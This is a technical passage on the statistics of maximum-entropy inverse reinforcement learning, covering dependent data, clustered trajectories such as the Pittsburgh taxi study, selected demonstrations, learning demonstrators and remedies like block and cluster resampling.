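The likelihood estimator takes the visited states as given, so a surplus of rain doesn't mislead it. Its first-order condition sets the sum of the scores to zero, where the score of a step is the derivative of log π_θ(a_t | s_t) in θ. At the true θ, the average score given the state and everything before it is

Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) ∇log π_θ(a | s_t) = ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) = ∇1 = 0.

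The scores form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has mean zero given the past. Scores from different steps are therefore uncorrelated. If step u comes before step t, the score at u is already known when the demonstrator chooses at t, so the expected product of the two scores is zero. The variance of the sum is then the sum of the variances, with no mixing-time factor. The features themselves are not a martingale difference sequence, because the expected feature at step t depends on the current state and hence on the past.

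The table gives the large-sample standard errors of both estimators in the weather example after 10,000 steps.

| Weather | Min-max estimator | Likelihood estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin toss at every step | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Changes with probability 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Never changes | Converges to −1.2 or B_θ | 0.023 |

The same idea gives a bound for finite samples. Suppose the analyst chooses the maximum-likelihood policy π̂ from a finite class of |Π| candidates that includes the true policy π. Let D²(s) = Σ_a (√p(a | s) − √π(a | s))² be the squared Hellinger distance between a candidate p and π at state s. The mean of √(p(a | s)/π(a | s)) over the demonstrator's actions at s is 1 − D²(s)/2.

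Divide each step's square-root ratio by this mean and multiply the results over all N steps. The product has expected value 1, whatever process generated the states. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's product exceeds |Π|/δ. For the most likely candidate π̂, the product of the square-root ratios alone is at least 1, because the data are at least as likely under π̂ as under π. Taking logarithms and using −log(1 − x) ≥ x gives

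(1/N) Σ_t D²(s_t) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N.

With 1,000 candidates, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right side is 0.002. In the two-action example, this keeps the estimated probability of the first action within about 0.04 of 0.731. This is a standard likelihood-ratio argument, like the one Foster, Block and Misra used for independent trajectories. It applies to behaviour cloning, and to the likelihood estimator if the candidates are the soft-optimal policies for a finite grid of weights.

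The bound applies to the error averaged over the states the demonstrator visited, so it needs no mixing assumption. It would hold for the driver on the island, but it would not limit the error at a toll road, which that driver never visited. Mixing matters when the analyst wants to bound the error averaged over the long-run distribution, as in the theorem of Belomestny and colleagues.

### Is the mixing-time factor necessary?

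Suppose the demonstrator in the weather example has one reward weight for rainy steps and another for dry ones. After 10,000 steps, about 5,000 will be rainy, give or take 500. Each weight then has a standard error of about 0.032, nearly the same as with independent weather. After only 100 steps, there is a 37% chance that the weather has never changed, which would leave one of the weights unknown. Slow mixing therefore requires a recording of some minimum length, but barely affects the error once the recording is long enough.

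Theorems about least-squares regression confirm this pattern. Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, study predictions from a time series in which the noise has mean zero given the past and the true function belongs to the assumed class. They prove that after an initial period the error is of the same order as with independent data, under a condition that limits how strongly rare, large values dominate the error. Their examples include finite Markov chains that eventually visit all their states in stable proportions. The condition also allows dependence that fades much more slowly than Belomestny and colleagues assume.

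*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) extends the conclusion to a wider range of function classes. It assumes β-mixing, meaning that the future is nearly independent of the distant past (this β is unrelated to temperature). The leading term of its bound does not depend directly on the mixing time. Both results concern squared error, while maximum-entropy methods fit log-probabilities, so neither covers the estimators here. They still suggest that a sharper analysis could remove τ_mix from the leading term when the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy.

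Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound for data from a single Markov chain, with smooth action values and a shaping function fixed in advance. On the hardest problems, no estimator can achieve a squared error of smaller order than the main term of their rate for neural networks, after τ_mix and the logarithms are removed from that term. Because the lower bound doesn't include the mixing time τ_mix, it leaves open whether the error must grow with τ_mix.

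The lower bound cannot show that the factor τ_mix is necessary, because its assumptions exclude slowly mixing chains. They require the probability density of the next state to be at least some p_min > 0 everywhere. At each step, the next state can therefore be treated as a uniform draw with probability p_min, regardless of the present state and action. After k steps, the distance from the long-run distribution is at most (1 − p_min)^k. If p_min = 0.5, the mixing time is at most 2. The constant in the lower bound also depends on p_min, so the theorem does not show how the error would grow as mixing slows down.

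### Several trajectories from each person

Datasets often contain many trajectories from a few people. Suppose that G people each supply m trajectories, so n = Gm. For one feature, let σ² be the variance of its return and ρ_φ the correlation between two trajectories of the same person. Trajectories from different people are independent. The sum over one person's trajectories has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

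mσ² + m(m − 1)ρ_φσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ_φ).

Adding up G people and dividing by n² gives

Var(φ̂) = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ_φ).

For 1,000 trajectories from 20 people with ρ_φ = 0.1, the last factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The data are equivalent to about 170 independent trajectories, and the true standard error is 2.4 times what a calculation assuming independence gives. As m grows with the same 20 people, the effective sample size approaches G/ρ_φ, which is 200 here, but never exceeds it.

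If everyone had the same reward and temperature and faced the same situations, ρ_φ would be zero, because knowing who produced a trajectory would not help predict it. A positive correlation is therefore often a sign that people have different rewards, and the pooled estimate may then not converge to their average. Suppose that in the two-action example half the population has θ = 0 and the other half has θ = 2, all with β = 1. The two halves take the first action 50% and 88% of the time, or 69% on average. The pooled estimate converges to the log-odds of 0.69, which is 0.80, while the average weight is 1.

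The correlation in this population is 0.17. With 20 people and 50 choices each, the standard error of the pooled estimate is 0.21, compared with 0.07 if one ignores who made which choice. The likelihood estimator has the same standard error because the two estimators coincide in this example. At every step, a person with θ = 2 is more likely to take the first action than the pooled model predicts, so that person's scores no longer have mean zero given the past.

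### The taxi data

The data in the original application of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are clustered in this way. Ziebart and colleagues recorded the positions of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. They divided more than 100,000 miles of driving into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They fitted one set of weights for all drivers on 20% of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. This implies about 1,850 training trips, or an average of 74 per driver.

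For each test trip, the researchers gave the model the start and destination and compared its most likely route with the actual one. On average, the two shared 78.8% of the distance, and 53.0% of the routes matched for at least 90% of their length. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route reached 72.4% and 43.1%. The closest competitor, which predicted the highest-reward route using weights from the older turn-by-turn model, reached 77.7% and 50.8%.

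The paper does not report the within-driver correlation, so the effective size of the training set is unknown. The table shows the formula's results if every driver contributed equally. Its last column is for a training set four times as large, about the size the same group used in a companion paper that trained on 80% of the trips.

| Correlation between trips of one driver | About 1,850 training trips | About 7,400 training trips |
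|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,850 | 7,400 |
| 0.01 | 1,070 | 1,870 |
| 0.1 | 223 | 243 |

If the correlation were 0.1, quadrupling the number of trips would add the equivalent of only 20 independent trips. Recruiting more drivers would help much more.

Some evidence suggests that route preferences differ between people. The companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), includes a survey of 21 students who drove regularly in the city. They chose among seven routes between the same two endpoints under six sets of conditions, such as the morning rush hour or after snow. No route was the favourite of more than eight students under any of the conditions. Students may vary more or less than professional drivers, but the taxi drivers' experience also varied widely, from one month to 40 years. Some drivers who shared a taxi also shared a recording device, so it may not be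 possible to separate all the drivers in the data.

Clustering also affects the significance of the test results. Ziebart and colleagues report that their model's improvements over all the others are significant at the 1% level, but they don't describe the test. If the trips were independent and the two models' results were unrelated, the gap between 53.0% and 50.8% would be 2.7 standard errors. With 296 test trips per driver, a correlation of 0.01 between trips by the same driver would reduce this to 1.4. But both models predicted the same trips, so a paired comparison could be much more precise. The data were split by trip, so the same drivers could appear in both the training and test sets. The results measure how well the model predicts new trips by these 25 drivers, and a new driver could be harder to predict.

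### Data chosen in the light of earlier data

Trajectories can also be dependent because an analyst uses earlier results to decide what to record next. The analyst might ask for more demonstrations where the reward is still uncertain, as in the active method of Villin, Freihaut and colleagues. If the analyst chooses only the environment or the starting state, the likelihood score still has mean zero given the past, because the calculation above holds for any state, however it arose. The Hellinger bound still holds for the same reason.

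Without a fixed distribution of starting states, φ(π) is not well defined, so the plain feature average no longer has a clear meaning. The min-max estimator can still work if the learner computes the expected features separately for each observed starting state, because the difference between a trajectory's features and that expectation again has mean zero given the past.

Choosing among finished demonstrations is far more damaging. Suppose a teacher watches the demonstrator choose twice and shows the learner the first action if it occurred at least once. The learner sees the first action 92.8% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the estimate of θ converges to 2.55 instead of 1. Both estimators fail because the recorded actions no longer follow the demonstrator's policy.

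Such selection may still be useful for teaching. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) let a teacher pick each demonstration based on the learner's current policy. They prove that teaching converges for a step-by-step version of the maximum-causal-entropy learner if the teacher fully knows how the learner updates. In a driving simulator, learners improved considerably faster with their teachers than with an uninformative one. The convergence guarantee requires a teacher that knows what the learner should learn, so it doesn't bound the error of a reward inferred from a passive sample.

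Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has to update while a single trajectory is in progress, for example to infer a gunman's intentions early enough to evacuate people. After each observed action, the algorithm completes the trajectory by simulating its current policy from that point. It then compares the features of the completed trajectory with those of one simulated from the start, and moves the weights one step. A penalty keeps the weights near a starting value learned from related tasks.

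They explicitly account for the dependence between successive steps, and prove that for linear rewards the regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps. Regret is the extra loss accumulated compared with the best fixed weights, and low regret need not mean a small error in the reward. Their loss also gives step t the weight γ^t, so later observations count for less. Without the penalty, minimising this loss over an endless recording in the two-action example gives an estimate only as precise as one from (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equally weighted choices. For γ = 0.99 that is 199 choices, which leaves a standard error of 0.16 even with endless data.

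### Demonstrators who learn

The arguments so far for the likelihood estimator assume that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed. If the probability of the first action at step t is p_t, the average score at the true θ is (p_t − p)/β, where p is the probability under the soft-optimal policy, so the average score is not zero while the demonstrator is still learning. For example, suppose that θ = β = 1, but the demonstrator chooses each of the two actions with equal probability for the first half of the recording and follows the soft-optimal policy for the second. The overall frequency of the first action then converges to 0.616, and both estimators converge to 0.47 instead of the true value of 1.

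If learning stops, the error it caused shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the recording continues. When the first 100 of 1,000 recorded choices are random, the estimate is around 0.89. Dropping those 100 choices removes the error. Researchers often let participants practise before recording starts, which Giles and Chan (2020) justify with simulations in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*.

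One experiment placed simulated demonstrators in a small grid world with 25 possible rewards, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. The learning demonstrators used Q-learning, which updates an estimate of each action's long-run value from experience, and chose actions by a softmax with temperature 0.5. When the observer assumed that these learners followed a fixed policy, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. Treating a fixed demonstrator as a learner was about equally harmful.

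An approximate model of the demonstrator's learning process was often enough to infer the reward. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that controls how much the demonstrator relies on rewards it has received rather than its own estimates of future value. When the true setting was 0.5, observers that assumed a value anywhere from 0 to 0.8 assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

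A learning demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than an expert. In another simulation, Giles and Chan used four rewards that differed only by potential shaping, so an expert's demonstrations carried no information about which was true, but the learner's early mistakes and corrections depended on the reward it received. At a temperature of 0.2, the observer became almost certain of the true reward within 500 trajectories. In the grid world, the learner was more informative than the expert at a temperature of 0.5 but less informative at 0.1. All these demonstrators were simulated, and the observer knew a great deal about how they learned.

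Other methods infer the reward from the direction in which a policy changes. If the demonstrator improves by gradient ascent on a linear reward, each update is the learning rate times a sum of the gradients of the feature expectations, weighted by θ, so the updates give linear equations for θ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the observer sees the policy's parameters after every update and a set of trajectories from each policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only the trajectories and estimates the policies with a variant of behaviour cloning, assuming that the learning rate is known and small.

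The two-action example shows how much easier it is to recover θ from the policy's parameters than from choices alone. Suppose the demonstrator adjusts the log-odds of the first action, starting from zero, by gradient ascent on expected reward with a learning rate of 0.1. The first update raises the log-odds by 0.025θ, so an observer who sees the log-odds before and after it can calculate θ exactly. If θ = 1 and the observer sees only 10,000 choices from before the update and 10,000 from after it, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.028, which is larger than the change itself. The change is easier to detect after more updates, but the choices made in between come from many different policies.

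### Remedies and what they assume

None of the works discussed here proves a bound on the reward error of the linear min-max or likelihood estimator for a single recording, clustered trajectories or a demonstrator who learns. The closest result, a theorem by Belomestny and colleagues, covers the policy-first estimator on a single recording that mixes. General statistical methods can still give usable error estimates, each under its own assumptions.

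For a long recording, the analyst can divide the steps into blocks much longer than the mixing time and treat well-separated blocks as independent. In the weather example, blocks of 345 steps are five mixing times long, and keeping every second block leaves 14 in 10,000 steps. The chance of any event involving these blocks differs from its value under independence by at most 13 × (1/4)⁵, or about 0.013. In practice, the analyst would fit the reward to all the data and use the variation between blocks only to estimate its standard error. The method assumes a fixed policy and a known upper limit on the mixing time. The analyst may not be able to infer that limit from the recording, since a chain that has never left one region gives little indication of how long it will stay there.

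For clustered data, the unit of observation should be the person rather than the trajectory. If the people are a random sample, their personal feature averages are independent, so the vector Bernstein inequality applies with the number of people, G, in place of the number of trajectories, n. If all features have the same within-person correlation, the squared curvature-weighted error is then d*(1 + (m − 1)ρ_φ)/n to leading order. The Bernstein inequality also adds a smaller remainder term to the bound on the squared error, and this term falls as 1/G² instead of 1/n². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't state this result, but it follows directly from their proof.

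Cluster-level resampling estimates the same uncertainty without a value for ρ_φ. The analyst draws G people at random with replacement, takes all of each person's trajectories, refits the reward and repeats this many times. The spread of the fitted weights approximates their standard error. In the population with weights of 0 and 2, the standard error would be about 0.21, while resampling individual choices would give 0.07. The procedure assumes that the people represent the population of interest, and the result is rough with only 20 or 25 of them. Resampling does not change the estimate, so the pooled weight would still converge to 0.80.

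If people have different rewards, the analyst can fit separate weights for each person. Ziebart and colleagues mention this option in their companion paper but pool all 25 drivers. Given a person's own weights and a fixed policy, that person's trajectories are independent again, and the bounds apply with m in place of n. However, each person's sample is much smaller than the pooled one. In the two-action example with θ = 1, 50 choices give a standard error of 0.32. With the 22 road features of the original taxi model, fitting separate weights would require estimating 550 numbers from about 1,850 trips. A compromise is to assume that the personal weights come from a common distribution, such as a normal, and to estimate its mean and spread together with the weights. This draws each person's estimate towards the average, most strongly for people with little data, but the result depends on whether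 the assumed distribution is roughly right.
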